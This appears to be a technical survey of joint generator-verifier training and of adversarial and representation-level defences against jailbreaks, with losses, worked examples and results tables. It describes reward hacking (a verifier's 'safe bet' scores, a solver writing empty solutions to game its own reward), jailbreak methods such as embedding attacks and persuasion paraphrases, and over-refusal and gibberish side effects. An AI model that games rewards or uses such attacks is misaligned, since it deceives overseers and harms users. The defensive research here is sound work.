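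*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) jointly trains one model to generate solutions and verify them. The verifier compares solutions in pairs, because models that grade solutions one at a time tend to give nearly all of them top marks. On one programming problem, a model gave 12 of 16 solutions 10 out of 10, although only four were correct, and the one it selected was too slow. When it compared solutions in pairs, it selected a correct one.

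One method ranks many solutions by comparing them in pairs. Each comparison's weight is the difference between the two scores divided by 9, with a small minimum. A solution's rating is the weight of its wins divided by the total weight of its comparisons. A solution that wins 9 to 3 and loses 5 to 6 is therefore rated 0.67/(0.67 + 0.11) = 0.86, because the win counts six times as much as the loss. Further comparisons go to pairs with similar ratings. Even without special training, this method raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the CodeContests benchmark from 66.1% with individual grading to 73.3%.

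In joint training, the model writes four solutions to a programming problem, and tests show which are correct. The same model then scores pairs of these solutions. With v for the score it gives a solution, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and y for the truth (1 if correct, 0 if not), the reward for judging solutions A and B is

r = ½ Σ over A and B of (1 − |v − y|), counting only scores with |v − y| ≤ 0.2

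Suppose A is correct and B is not. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give ½ × (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.9. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give only 0.45, because 0.3 is too far from 0.

The limit of 0.2 prevents a failure that Singh and colleagues call the "safe bet". Without the limit, a verifier could score every solution 0.5 and always receive a reward of 0.5, which matches the average reward for guessing boldly but carries no risk. The limit reduces the reward for a score of 0.5 to zero.

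In the second failure, the solver learns to write empty solutions. If both solutions in a pair are wrong, the verifier earns its reward by scoring both near 0, which is easiest when they are empty. One model plays both roles, so it can increase its total reward by leaving its solutions empty. Suppose real attempts at a hard problem succeed 10% of the time and the verifier earns 0.6 on them. With equal weights, the total is 0.7. Empty solutions earn nothing for solving but 1.0 for verifying, for a total of 1.0.

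The remedy is to train the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct solution. Two empty solutions then earn no reward in either role. The self-verification study similarly drops problems for which every answer was wrong. It also balances correct and incorrect answers within each batch, so that a verifier can't do well by always giving the same verdict.

The remedy has a drawback for detection. A verifier trained this way is never trained on pairs in which both solutions are wrong, but in use all the candidates may be wrong. It may then give one of them a high score because it looks better than the others. Anyone using such a verifier to reject outputs should test it on problems that the generator never solves.

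Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 150 steps and compared it with a model trained on the same budget with eight solutions per problem and no verification. Joint training raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. When choosing among 16 solutions, the jointly trained model reached 53.9% on the older LiveCodeBench, compared with 47.4% for a model trained to grade solutions individually. Training on solutions collected in advance from the original model gave worse results on every benchmark, so fresh examples helped in training verifiers, unlike fresh rejected answers in *SODA*.

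### Signs of trouble

A trainer should log at least the following during training:

- Answer length. Steady growth may mean that the judge rewards length, as happened with the frozen discriminator. Answers that shrink towards nothing may mean that the model earns more from judging empty solutions than from solving problems. The average length of the reference answers to the same prompts is a useful baseline.
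- Variety. Count repeated openings and identical answers to the same prompt. Some narrowing is normal when a question has one right answer. On open-ended prompts, it may mean that the generator has settled on a few texts that score well. If an ordinary model at a lower sampling temperature does equally well on both quality and variety, the adversarial training has added nothing.
- Discriminator accuracy near 50%. The student may have matched the teacher, or the discriminator may be too weak. To find out, train a new discriminator on the same answers and see whether it can tell them apart. In Ma and colleagues' GAD run, accuracy averaged 89%, so a reading near 50% is more likely to be a fault than a success. It fell below 50% six times in 748 updates, and once with persistent negatives. Below 50%, the discriminator mostly prefers the student's answers to the teacher's, and the reward may be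 pointing the wrong way.
- Discriminator accuracy near 100%. The discriminator may be too strong, or it may rely on a superficial feature such as formatting. Training can still work if the student's own answers get clearly different scores, as they did for Wu and colleagues, so check the spread within each group. If the spread is tiny, the student is learning from noise.
- Reward that rises while independent quality falls. This is the clearest sign that the generator is exploiting the judge. The independent measure can be hidden tests, human labels or another judge, provided that it played no part in training or in choosing the final version. A flat reward is harder to interpret when the discriminator keeps learning, because the student may be improving while the discriminator becomes stricter.

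## Adversarial training against harmful prompts

In this setting, an output is valid if it is harmless. To stop people from tricking a generator into writing harmful text, trainers search for the version of a harmful request that is most likely to get a harmful answer, then train the generator to refuse it.

### The data and the training loop

The training data contain harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a safe one. They also contain ordinary requests with good answers, which keep the generator from learning to refuse everything.

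Xhonneux and colleagues took harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for testing jailbreaks, and ordinary requests from UltraChat, a large set of chatbot conversations. Their safe answer to every harmful request was "Sorry, I can't do that." In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues had one language model write harmful requests, a compliant model answer them and a cautious model refuse them.

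The phrasing of the requests matters too. Most harmful requests in these datasets are commands that start with words like "Tell me", and an earlier model trained on such data had apparently learned to refuse that sentence pattern. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered a harmful request when they phrased it politely.

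One round of training goes as follows:

1. The training code draws a batch, for example 8 harmful requests and 56 ordinary ones.
2. With the generator's weights fixed, it searches for the change to each harmful request that makes the harmful answer most likely.
3. On the changed requests, it computes one loss that falls as the safe answer becomes more likely and another that falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely.
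4. On the ordinary requests, which stay unchanged, it computes the usual next-token loss.
5. The optimiser adjusts the weights, and the next round searches again with the updated generator.

The adversary here tries to elicit one particular harmful answer, whereas in Mądry and colleagues' min-max objective it only tries to make the right answer less likely.

Searching for new attacks in every round of training is worth the computation. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B using only attacks that came from the original model. At least one of their test attacks then succeeded on 52.5% of harmful requests, compared with 25% when they searched again in every round. The search itself is also essential. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on the same kind of data, the success rate of one strong attack fell by 52.5 points with perturbations but only 2.5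 points without them.

### Where to look for the worst case

Searching for adversarial prompts among actual words is the most realistic approach, because an attacker could send the resulting prompts. R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024 together with HarmBench, trains the model on harmful requests with an added string of tokens that makes a harmful answer more likely. Xhonneux and colleagues count that producing one such example takes 2,570 forward and backward passes through the model.

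Continuous adversarial training needs only 20 passes for ten steps of projected gradient descent, which can move each token's embedding by up to a radius ε. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needs about 166 million passes, while continuous adversarial training needs 234,000, or about 1/708 as many. The 1/299 mentioned earlier is for CAPO, a variant that needs no ordinary data.

Latent adversarial training searches for attacks in the generator's hidden representations instead of its input. Sheshadri and colleagues expected this to work better because inner layers represent more abstract features. They perturbed four evenly spaced layers, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation at each, and this usually worked better than perturbing one layer. They perturbed only the representations at the prompt's token positions, because the adversary and the generator are trained on different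 answers.

Their full method, which also perturbs the embeddings, took 9 times as many passes as plain refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. But their method can be hard to reproduce. On Zephyr-7B, Dékány and colleagues found that making the model more robust this way noticeably reduced its accuracy and its willingness to answer harmless requests. On Llama-3-8B, they could not match the released model using the published code.

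MixAT, a method by Dékány and colleagues, combines paraphrasing with embedding perturbations. A language model first paraphrases the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the training code then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings. A small region around the original request would not contain such a paraphrase, so starting from the paraphrase shifts the search toward prompts like those real attackers use. MixAT does this for half of the batches and perturbs the plain request in the other half. With too many paraphrases, the model became less robust to plain harmful requests.

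An alternative to MixAT alternates between training on unperturbed paraphrases and training on perturbed plain requests. When Llama-3-8B was trained this way, at least one attack worked on 37.5% of requests, compared with 25% for MixAT. The test had only 40 requests, so the difference is five requests.

Dékány and colleagues estimated these costs for training Zephyr-7B:

| Training examples | Steps | Time and hardware | Cost |
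|---|---|---|---|
| Actual words (R2D2) | 2,000 | 16 h on eight A100s | $192 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 760 | 6 h 40 min on two A100s | $20 |
| Perturbed hidden representations | 100 | 1 h 40 min on one H200 | $8 |
| Paraphrases | 300 | 2 h 50 min on two A100s | $9 |
| Perturbed paraphrases (MixAT) | 300 | 4 h on two A100s | $11 |
| MixAT with some R2D2-style examples | 300 | 16 h on one H200 | $80 |

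MixAT takes less total time than ordinary continuous training only because it runs for fewer steps. Each MixAT step takes about 48 seconds, compared with 32 for continuous training. In the last row, only 10% of the examples came from a search over words, but they made training take nearly eight times as long as it did with MixAT on the same hardware.

### A contrast between two answers

With y⁺ for the safe answer and y⁻ for the harmful one, the loss of continuous adversarial training is

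L = −log [ p(y⁺ | x + δ) / p(y⁻ | x + δ) ] − log p(y_o | x_o)

averaged over the data. Here x + δ is the harmful request with perturbed embeddings, and x_o and y_o are an ordinary request and its answer. The first term contrasts two answers to the same perturbed prompt. Unlike the DPO loss, it involves no reference model and does not level off once the safe answer is far ahead.

Suppose the safe answer has a probability of 0.2 and the harmful one 0.1. The log ratio is log 2, or 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.001, the log ratio rises to log 900, or 6.8, and the loss falls by 6.1.

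The loss keeps falling without limit as the harmful answer becomes less likely. Raising the probability of the safe answer from 0.9 to 1 would lower the loss by only 0.1, but cutting the probability of the harmful answer from 0.001 to 0.000001 would lower it by another 6.9. The second change would make almost no difference to users, yet the optimiser would keep pushing that probability down. Xhonneux and colleagues found in early experiments that the push against harmful answers tended to dominate training, and that the affected models stopped answering harmless requests.

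Their remedy is a threshold c for each of the two losses. When a loss ℓ falls below c, they replace it with

0.999c + 0.001ℓ

which cuts its gradient to a thousandth. (The formula in their paper has the inequality the other way round, but their text describes limiting the low values.) The threshold is 0.5 for −log p(y⁺), which corresponds to a probability of 0.61, and −5 for log p(y⁻), which corresponds to 0.007. In the example, both answers have passed their thresholds by the end, so training on them would almost have stopped. For long answers, these values make sense only as averages per token, since the probability of a whole answer is far below 0.007 from the start.

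The best thresholds vary by model. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, stopped earlier, at thresholds of 1.0 and −3. They measured answer quality as the share of answers that a judge preferred to those of an older model. Vicuna-7B scored 76.9% before training, 23.6% after training with the original thresholds and 36.7% with the new ones. But on Llama-3.1-8B, the new thresholds lowered the score from 52.5% to 45.7%.

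Another option is to use −log(1 − p(y⁻)) for the harmful answer, as R2D2 does. This loss should avoid the problem because it can't fall below zero, but Xhonneux and colleagues tried it and could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

CAPO limits the contrast by comparing the generator with the original model. Its loss is

(h − 1/(2β))²

where h is how much the log ratio of the two answers has grown compared with the original model on the unperturbed prompt. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. If the original log ratio is 0.69, the loss is 4 when h is 0, and it reaches zero when the log ratio is 2.69, at which point the safe answer is about 15 times as likely as the harmful one. At 6.8, the loss is 16.9, so overshooting this far is worse than not improving at all. The loss controls only the difference, so both answers could still become less likely together, as can happen with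 DPO.

Sheshadri and colleagues instead penalise changes in the generator's predictions on ordinary requests. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much the generator's probability distribution differs from the original model's. They found that this generally worked better than adding ordinary training examples.

A separate problem is that averaging the loss gives every harmful request the same weight, even when the generator already handles most of them well. Zhang and colleagues weight each request in proportion to exp(L/t), where L is its loss and t acts like the temperature in a contrastive loss. With losses of 1 and 3, the harder request gets 88% of the weight at t = 1 and 55% at t = 10.

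This can lead to over-refusal. On Llama-3-8B, a version that learned t during training blocked every attack in the tests but answered only 65% of the harmless requests. A version that recalculated t at each step kept the model about as useful as ordinary continuous training did, and reduced the average attack success rate from 6.25% to 4.5%.

### Why perturbing embeddings helps against real prompts

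Attackers send words, so training on perturbed embeddings might not protect against them. Xhonneux and colleagues found that models with a lower loss under embedding attacks also had a lower loss under one word-level attack, with a correlation of 0.99. Their reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Fu and Wang looked for a theoretical explanation by studying a linear transformer, which has no softmax in its attention, on a regression task. Each prompt contains N examples of a linear rule, each with an input x and its value y = w · x, followed by a new input whose value the model must predict. The rule changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples. An embedding matrix W first turns each x into Wx.

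During training, the adversary may move each example's embedding by up to ε. At test time, a different adversary changes the inputs themselves, moving each of the last M examples by up to ρ. This stands in for an attacker who adds text to the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's error under this attack is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + constant

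The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches vectors along each independent direction, and σ_min is the smallest of them. A larger training radius ε in the embedding space lowers the bound for attacks on the original inputs.

The singular values matter because large ones raise the numerator and very small ones lower the denominator. For singular values of 2 and 0.5 and a radius of 1, the fraction is 16.06/1.06, or about 15. If both singular values are 1.25, which has the same average, it is 4.88/3.44, or about 1.4. Fu and Wang therefore add a regulariser to the loss of continuous adversarial training:

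β Σ (σᵢ − σ̄)²

where σ̄ is the average singular value of the generator's embedding matrix and β sets the strength of the regulariser.

The theorem's setting differs from that of real language models. It assumes special starting weights and a simplified training loss, and its adversary only makes predictions less accurate, whereas jailbreaks are meant to elicit harmful text. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the error, so lowering the bound does not guarantee a lower error.

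The constant in the bound is a more serious limitation. In the proof, it is twice the error of a model that always predicts zero. No attack can affect such a model, so it satisfies the bound but is useless, like a text generator that refuses every request. For a given embedding matrix, a larger radius also shrinks the trained model's predictions towards zero. The theorem therefore explains why a larger radius makes a model harder to influence, but does not show that the model stays useful.

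Fu and Wang tested the regulariser on six language models and six attacks. Four of the attacks add text to the end of a request and two rewrite the whole prompt. In this table, attack success is the average over the six attacks, and quality is the judge's preference score described above:

| Model | Attack success: original | Continuous training | With regulariser | Quality: original | Continuous training | With regulariser |
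|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

The regulariser made attacks on Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 less successful but slightly reduced the models' quality. With it, Vicuna and Mistral kept much more of their quality, but slightly more attacks succeeded. Llama-3.1 did worse on both measures, and Gemma hardly changed.

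Some of these differences may be unrelated to singular values. Fu and Wang weighted the contrast between safe and harmful answers by 0.5 in ordinary continuous training but by only 0.1 with the regulariser. A weaker contrast could by itself preserve quality and let more attacks succeed, as happened on Vicuna and Mistral. A comparison with equal contrast weights would show whether the regulariser helps. Changing β from 0.2 to 1 made little consistent difference, and Fu and Wang suspect that the optimiser's rescaling of gradients cancels much of the change. The regulariser added between 9% and 36% to the training time.

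### Latent training without a target answer

In Sheshadri and colleagues' latent training, the adversary tries to produce one prewritten harmful answer. Real jailbreaks can also lead to harmful role-play, code or text in another language. In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) drop the prewritten answer and search for many different perturbations at once.

The adversary starts with 64 random directions and adds each of them to the hidden representations at layer 10. For each direction, it measures the average change at layer 20 over a batch of harmful requests. These 64 average changes form the columns of a matrix, and the adversary adjusts the directions to increase the matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values).

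The nuclear norm favours changes that are large and point in different directions. Two changes of length 3 have a nuclear norm of 4.2 if they point in the same direction and 6 if they are perpendicular. Averaging over requests also favours directions that have a similar effect on all of them.

This objective leads to harmful outputs even though it does not include a measure of harm. In one run, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% with random directions to 67% after nine steps, and the harmful outputs also became more varied in meaning.

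The generator then learns to refuse harmful requests under all these perturbations. On ordinary requests, a KL penalty keeps it close to the original model under the same perturbations. The data contain no harmful answers, so the loss on harmful requests is −log p(refusal), without a contrast between two answers. This loss can't fall below zero, so no threshold is needed for harmful requests.

Chen and colleagues tested the method against seven kinds of attack. In the table, harm is the average StrongREJECT score, a rating of how much harmful help an answer gives, and over-refusal is the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model refused:

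| Model | Harm: original | Fixed target | No target | Over-refusal: original | Fixed target | No target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 5.6% | 21.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 10.0% | 38.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

The gain was largest for requests disguised as code. On Qwen2.5, their harm score fell from 19.9 with a fixed target to 6.3 without one. On Llama-3, an attack that puts several examples in the prompt worked slightly better against the new method (7.5 versus 6.8). All three models still refused more harmless requests than before training. The over-refusal test comes from the same collection as some of the training requests, so refusal rates may be higher on other harmless requests.

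The variety of the directions seems to matter more than their number. In an experiment with 512 directions, training on the 64 most dissimilar ones made Qwen2.5 as robust as training on all of them did. Training on a single targeted direction left it clearly more vulnerable.

Chen and colleagues report 0.31 passes per perturbation, compared with 20 for the targeted method, but this counts a pass over 64 perturbed copies as one. The advantage comes from running the copies in parallel. Finding one perturbation takes 0.012 seconds on average instead of 0.85, but the search needs about 64 times as much memory for the model's intermediate values. They also note that adding a fixed direction explores only representations near the original, while the full range of jailbreaks is probably more complicated.

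### Choices to fix before a run

- Radius. For 7-billion-parameter models, Xhonneux and colleagues set it to between 0.05 and 0.075 of the average length of a token embedding. For Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini, their text gives 0.1 but their table of settings gives 0.3 for continuous training, so anyone repeating the work should try both. Hidden representations need their own values. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a version of latent adversarial training with a limit of 6.0. Chen and colleagues used a perturbation of length 15 on Qwen2.5-7B but 1.5 on the other two models. On Qwen2.5, larger values made the model refuse more harmless requests and slightly less robust.
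- Number of steps. Ten is common, and the sparse autoencoder work used 16. The steps have to be long enough to reach the limit. Fu and Wang's ten steps of 0.01 can cover a distance of 0.1, twice their radius. A single large step may be enough for a first trial. On Gemma-2B, CAPO with one step reduced the success of a word-level attack about as much as with ten, but lowered accuracy slightly more.
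- Layer. Token embeddings are the simplest choice and have only one radius to tune. For hidden representations, four evenly spaced layers are a reasonable start. The target-free method needs one layer for the perturbation and a deeper one for measuring its effect.
- Share of ordinary data. Xhonneux and colleagues used seven ordinary requests for every harmful one. CAPO uses none, since its loss already refers to the original model. The trainer should then check for refusals in the chat format that users will see, because many standard benchmarks leave it out. In that format, Zephyr-7B refused 217 of 5,700 multiple-choice questions after continuous adversarial training and none before.

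Developers can adjust part of the trade-off between robustness and usefulness after training. These methods often train adapters, small matrices added to the model's weights, and Dékány and colleagues found that scaling them changes how cautious the model is. For MixAT on Zephyr-7B, multiplying the adapters by a factor between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness. Above 1, the model began to refuse too much.

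## Separating harmful from harmless representations inside a model

A valid output in this section is again a harmless one. A model trained to refuse can still write harmful text if a new kind of prompt gets past the refusal. Three methods from 2024 and 2025 therefore change the model's hidden representations so that it can't coherently continue a harmful answer, whatever prompt led to it.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) gives two reasons for this approach. Training data can cover the main kinds of harmful output more easily than all the prompts that might produce them. Generation also takes many steps, and each step is another chance to interrupt a harmful answer.

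A generator computes the same hidden representations for a text whether it is reading or writing the text, so trainers can run finished conversations through the model instead of first tricking it into writing harmful text.

### Four properties

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, list four properties that the new representations should have:

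1. Harmless representations stay close to their old positions, so that the model handles ordinary requests as before.
2. Harmful representations leave their old positions, because the model may still turn anything found there into harmful text.
3. Harmful representations move away from harmless ones, so that the model can distinguish them.
4. Harmful representations gather together, so that the model gives much the same reply to every harmful request instead of a detailed answer to each.

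The three methods have different training losses, and each loss rewards a different set of these properties:

| Property | Circuit breakers | Representation bending | Triplet method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless ones stay put | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful ones leave their old positions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful and harmless ones separate | No | No | Yes |
| Harmful ones gather together | No | Yes | Yes |

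Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* that a model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts were further apart after training with their method, especially in the later layers, even though the loss doesn't reward this separation.

### Circuit breakers: a push that stops at a right angle

Zou and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and train adapters on another copy. For a harmful text, the loss is

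L_harmful = max(0, cos(old, new))

where "old" is the frozen model's hidden representation and "new" is the trained model's. For a harmless text, the loss is the distance between the two. The weight on the harmful loss falls from α to α/2 during training, while the weight on the harmless loss rises from 0 to α/2.

Suppose the old vector is (1, 0). If the new vector is (0.8, 0.6), their cosine similarity and the loss are both 0.8. When training has turned the new vector to (0, 1), the two are at right angles and the loss is 0. Turning it further, to (−0.6, 0.8), would make the similarity negative, but the loss would stay at 0. The gradient is therefore zero from the right angle onwards, so the loss no longer turns the vector.

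This keeps training stable, but it doesn't determine where the harmful representations end up. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the original one, so two harmful texts can move to unrelated places. Zou and colleagues also tried pulling all harmful representations towards one fixed random direction, but training did not converge.

A model such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuses most harmful requests, so text in which a harmful answer follows such a request is unusual for it. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from some of the training examples, leaving only the harmful answers. They also added refusals to the harmless data so that training would not damage the model's ability to refuse.

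Training took 20 minutes on one A100 GPU. On Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate over ten test settings fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, overturned the result against embedding attacks, reaching a 100% success rate with a few simple changes to such an attack. These attacks need access to the model's inner workings, so they are a greater concern for models that anyone can download.

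### Representation bending: a push without a limit

Yousefpour and colleagues replace the angle with a distance. Their loss is

L = ½‖v_safe‖ − α‖v_harm‖ − βC + γKL

where v_safe is the change in the representation of a safe text, v_harm is the change for a harmful one, and KL is the same penalty on changed predictions as in latent adversarial training. C is the average cosine similarity between the new representations of texts that begin with a harmful request. Some of these texts end in a harmful answer and others in a refusal, so raising C should draw the harmful answers towards the refusals.

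The second term has no lower limit. With α = 1, moving a harmful representation from a distance of 10 to 20 lowers the loss by 10, and so does moving it from 1,000 to 1,010. The gradient of a vector's length has the same size however long the vector is, so the push does not weaken with distance. The loss of continuous adversarial training has a similar flaw.

The trainer therefore has to stop at the right moment and balance the weights by hand. Yousefpour and colleagues report that the method is sometimes sensitive to these weights. With well-chosen settings, it reduced the average success rate of eight attacks on Llama-3-8B from 34.0% to 3.1%.

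### The triplet method: a push with a margin

Simko and colleagues use a triplet loss, which stops once one distance exceeds another by a set margin. Their loss for a harmful text is

L_harmful = max(0, d(new, centre) − d(new, old) + m)

where d is a distance, m is the margin, and the centre is the average of the new harmful representations in the batch. Suppose a harmful representation is 0.4 from the centre and 0.5 from its old position, and the margin is 0.3. The loss is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.2. If training moves the representation to 0.7 from its old position without changing its distance to the centre, the loss is zero and the push stops. Moving it even further away would gain nothing.

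For a harmless text, the loss is

L_harmless = max(0, d(old, new) − d(new, centre) + m)

which keeps the new representation near its old position and away from the harmful centre. (One equation in their paper measures the second distance from the harmful representation instead, but their algorithm uses the harmless one, which fits their description.)

Circuit breakers and representation bending are close to special cases of this loss. If the distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, the margin is 1 and there is no centre, the harmful loss becomes

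max(0, 1 − (1 − cos)) = max(0, cos)

which is the circuit-breaker loss. Representation bending corresponds to a margin so large that no representation ever reaches it.

In their experiments, Simko and colleagues used margins of 500 for harmless texts and 1,500 for harmful ones, far above 0.3. Margins this large still limit how far training pushes representations apart, but the limit is high. The distance measure combines Euclidean and cosine distance in equal parts. Cosine distance can't exceed 2, so nearly all of the required difference has to come from Euclidean distance.

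### Producing hard negatives with an attack module

The representations of plain harmful requests may be poor training examples, because the model already refuses most of these requests. The dangerous cases are those in which an attack has stopped the model from refusing. Simko and colleagues produce these cases during training with an attack module, a small linear layer inserted between two layers of the model. The module changes the hidden representations that pass through it and is trained to make harmful answers more likely.

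The perturbed representations that the attack module finds serve as hard negatives because they resemble harmless ones. A contrastive loss then moves them away from harmless ones, so the method combines adversarial and contrastive training. CLAPS also made its negatives by perturbing hidden representations, but it used a single gradient step on a correct output. Latent adversarial training searches for perturbations much as the attack module does, but it then trains the model's answers instead of the positions of its representations.

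Training proceeds as follows:

1. Every 30 steps, the training code picks a random layer from the first 20 or so and trains a new attack module there. It updates the module at every second step in between, so that the attack keeps working as the model changes.
2. It draws a batch of harmless and harmful conversations, and the frozen original model computes their old representations in layers 20 to 31.
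3. The model in training computes the new ones. About 30% of the harmful representations come from runs with the attack module switched on, and the rest from ordinary runs.
4. The code averages the new harmful representations to get the centre.
5. It computes 0.5 × L_harmless + 0.4 × L_harmful + 0.9 × KL, with the KL penalty on harmless texts only.
6. The optimiser updates the adapters, and the next step begins.

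Because the module keeps changing layers, the model can't protect itself by learning to resist a change at one particular layer.

### What the experiments found

Simko and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 10,000 harmless samples from UltraChat and 10,000 harmful samples from two collections of jailbreak prompts and answers. Training and testing took about 2,000 GPU hours in total.

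They report that attack success on Llama 3 8B fell from 29% to 5% for embedding attacks and from 14% to 0% for a word-level attack guided by reinforcement learning. The starting figures are those of the public circuit-breaker model. The undefended model's rates were much higher. The two results also come from different versions of the method and from different judges:

| Model | Word-level attack: HarmBench judge | Word-level attack: StrongREJECT judge | Embedding attack: HarmBench judge | Embedding attack: StrongREJECT judge |
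|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 52.5% | 40.0% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 3.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| Representation bending | 11.3% | 6.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Triplet | 0% | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Triplet with attack module | 3.8% | 2.5% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

No single model achieved both reductions. The version without the attack module achieved the fall from 14% to 0%, as judged by HarmBench, and the version with it achieved the fall from 29% to 5%, as judged by StrongREJECT.

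The judges' scores differ most on embedding attacks. Simko and colleagues explain that the HarmBench judge tends to base its score on the first few tokens of an answer, while StrongREJECT rates how useful the whole answer would be. If a model starts to comply and then lapses into nonsense, the HarmBench judge therefore counts the attack as a success, but StrongREJECT does not. StrongREJECT is the fairer measure here because the aim is to prevent a coherent continuation.

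The samples are small. Simko and colleagues tested embedding attacks on 41 requests, so the fall from 29% to 5% is from 12 requests to 2. They ran the word-level attack on only 80 requests because each one takes about two GPU hours. Circuit breakers failed on 11 of those. The embedding test was demanding, though, because they ran six versions of the attack on each request and counted the most harmful result. Using several versions mattered because different ones worked on different defences. One version succeeded on 20% of requests against representation bending but 2% against circuit breakers, while another succeeded on 2% against representation bending and 12% against circuit breakers.

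The gains were smaller on Mistral 7B. Embedding attacks succeeded on 34% of requests against the triplet method and 41% against circuit breakers when scored with StrongREJECT. The triplet method did worse than circuit breakers when scored with HarmBench, with attacks succeeding on 98% of requests compared with 85%.

### Which parts of the loss matter

Simko and colleagues also trained versions of the Llama model with parts of the loss removed. This is a cleaner comparison than the one with the public models, which other groups had trained on different data. The table gives success rates for embedding attacks, as judged by StrongREJECT:

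| Version | Attack success | Requests out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to circuit breakers | 22.0% | 9 |
| Adds gathering of harmful representations | 7.3% | 3 |
| Adds separation from harmless ones | 12.2% | 5 |
| Adds the attack module | 4.9% | 2 |

Gathering the harmful representations brought the largest improvement. Separating them from harmless ones, which only the triplet loss rewards, made no clear difference. That version did slightly worse against embedding attacks and slightly better against a standard word-level attack.

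Simko and colleagues also tested whether the change carries over to altered texts. They rewrote harmful conversations with random capital letters and in five other languages. For each conversation, they found the altered version whose representation moved least and divided its movement by that of the original. Measured by Euclidean distance, the average ratio was 0.63 for circuit breakers, 0.70 for representation bending and 0.80 for the triplet method. A high ratio shows that the training also affects altered texts, but it doesn't measure whether the resulting answers are harmless.

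### Effects on ordinary tasks

In Simko and colleagues' tests, the triplet method had little effect on ordinary tasks. With the attack module, Llama's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.9% on GSM8K and from 63.7% to 63.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

The public representation-bending model's score on GSM8K fell 26 points to 49.1%. In one example, the model was asked how many insects were in a garden with 50 ants and half as many bugs. It set up the calculation correctly, then produced a string of meaningless syllables. Yousefpour and colleagues had found an average drop of only 1.2 points across eight benchmarks, including GSM8K. The GSM8K drop alone would lower that average by 3.3 points, so the two groups' models or test settings probably differed.

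### Broken text instead of a refusal

These losses can cause a model to answer a harmless request with gibberish if it treats the request as harmful. Many tests miss this failure because they count refusals by searching for phrases like "I can't help".

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, measured this directly. They gave each model harmless requests that sound risky and counted the share of gibberish answers:

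| Method | Gibberish, Llama 3 8B | Gibberish, Mistral 7B | Change in refusals, Llama 3 8B | Change in refusals, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 77.1% | 22.1% | −48.6 points | −2.4 points |
| Representation bending | 0.1% | 10.0% | +9.2 points | +9.9 points |
| Triplet | 28.4% | 33.6% | −1.1 points | +17.6 points |

Judged by refusals alone, circuit breakers seem to have made Llama far more helpful. In fact, most of its answers were unreadable.

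The 77% figure doesn't apply to everyday use. Wertheizer and colleagues used circuit breakers they had retrained and chose requests that would sound dangerous. On ordinary chat requests, Zou and colleagues found that the combined rate of refusals and improbable text on Llama rose only from 2.2% to 6.2%.

The results for the triplet method on Mistral are harder to reconcile. Wertheizer and colleagues found that it lowered the MMLU score by 32.3 points, while Simko and colleagues had found almost no change. The outcome may depend heavily on the settings or the training run.

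Representation bending produced the least gibberish, perhaps because its loss pulls the representations of harmful answers and refusals together. The triplet loss pulls harmful answers towards an average of harmful answers only, so it does not direct them towards a refusal.

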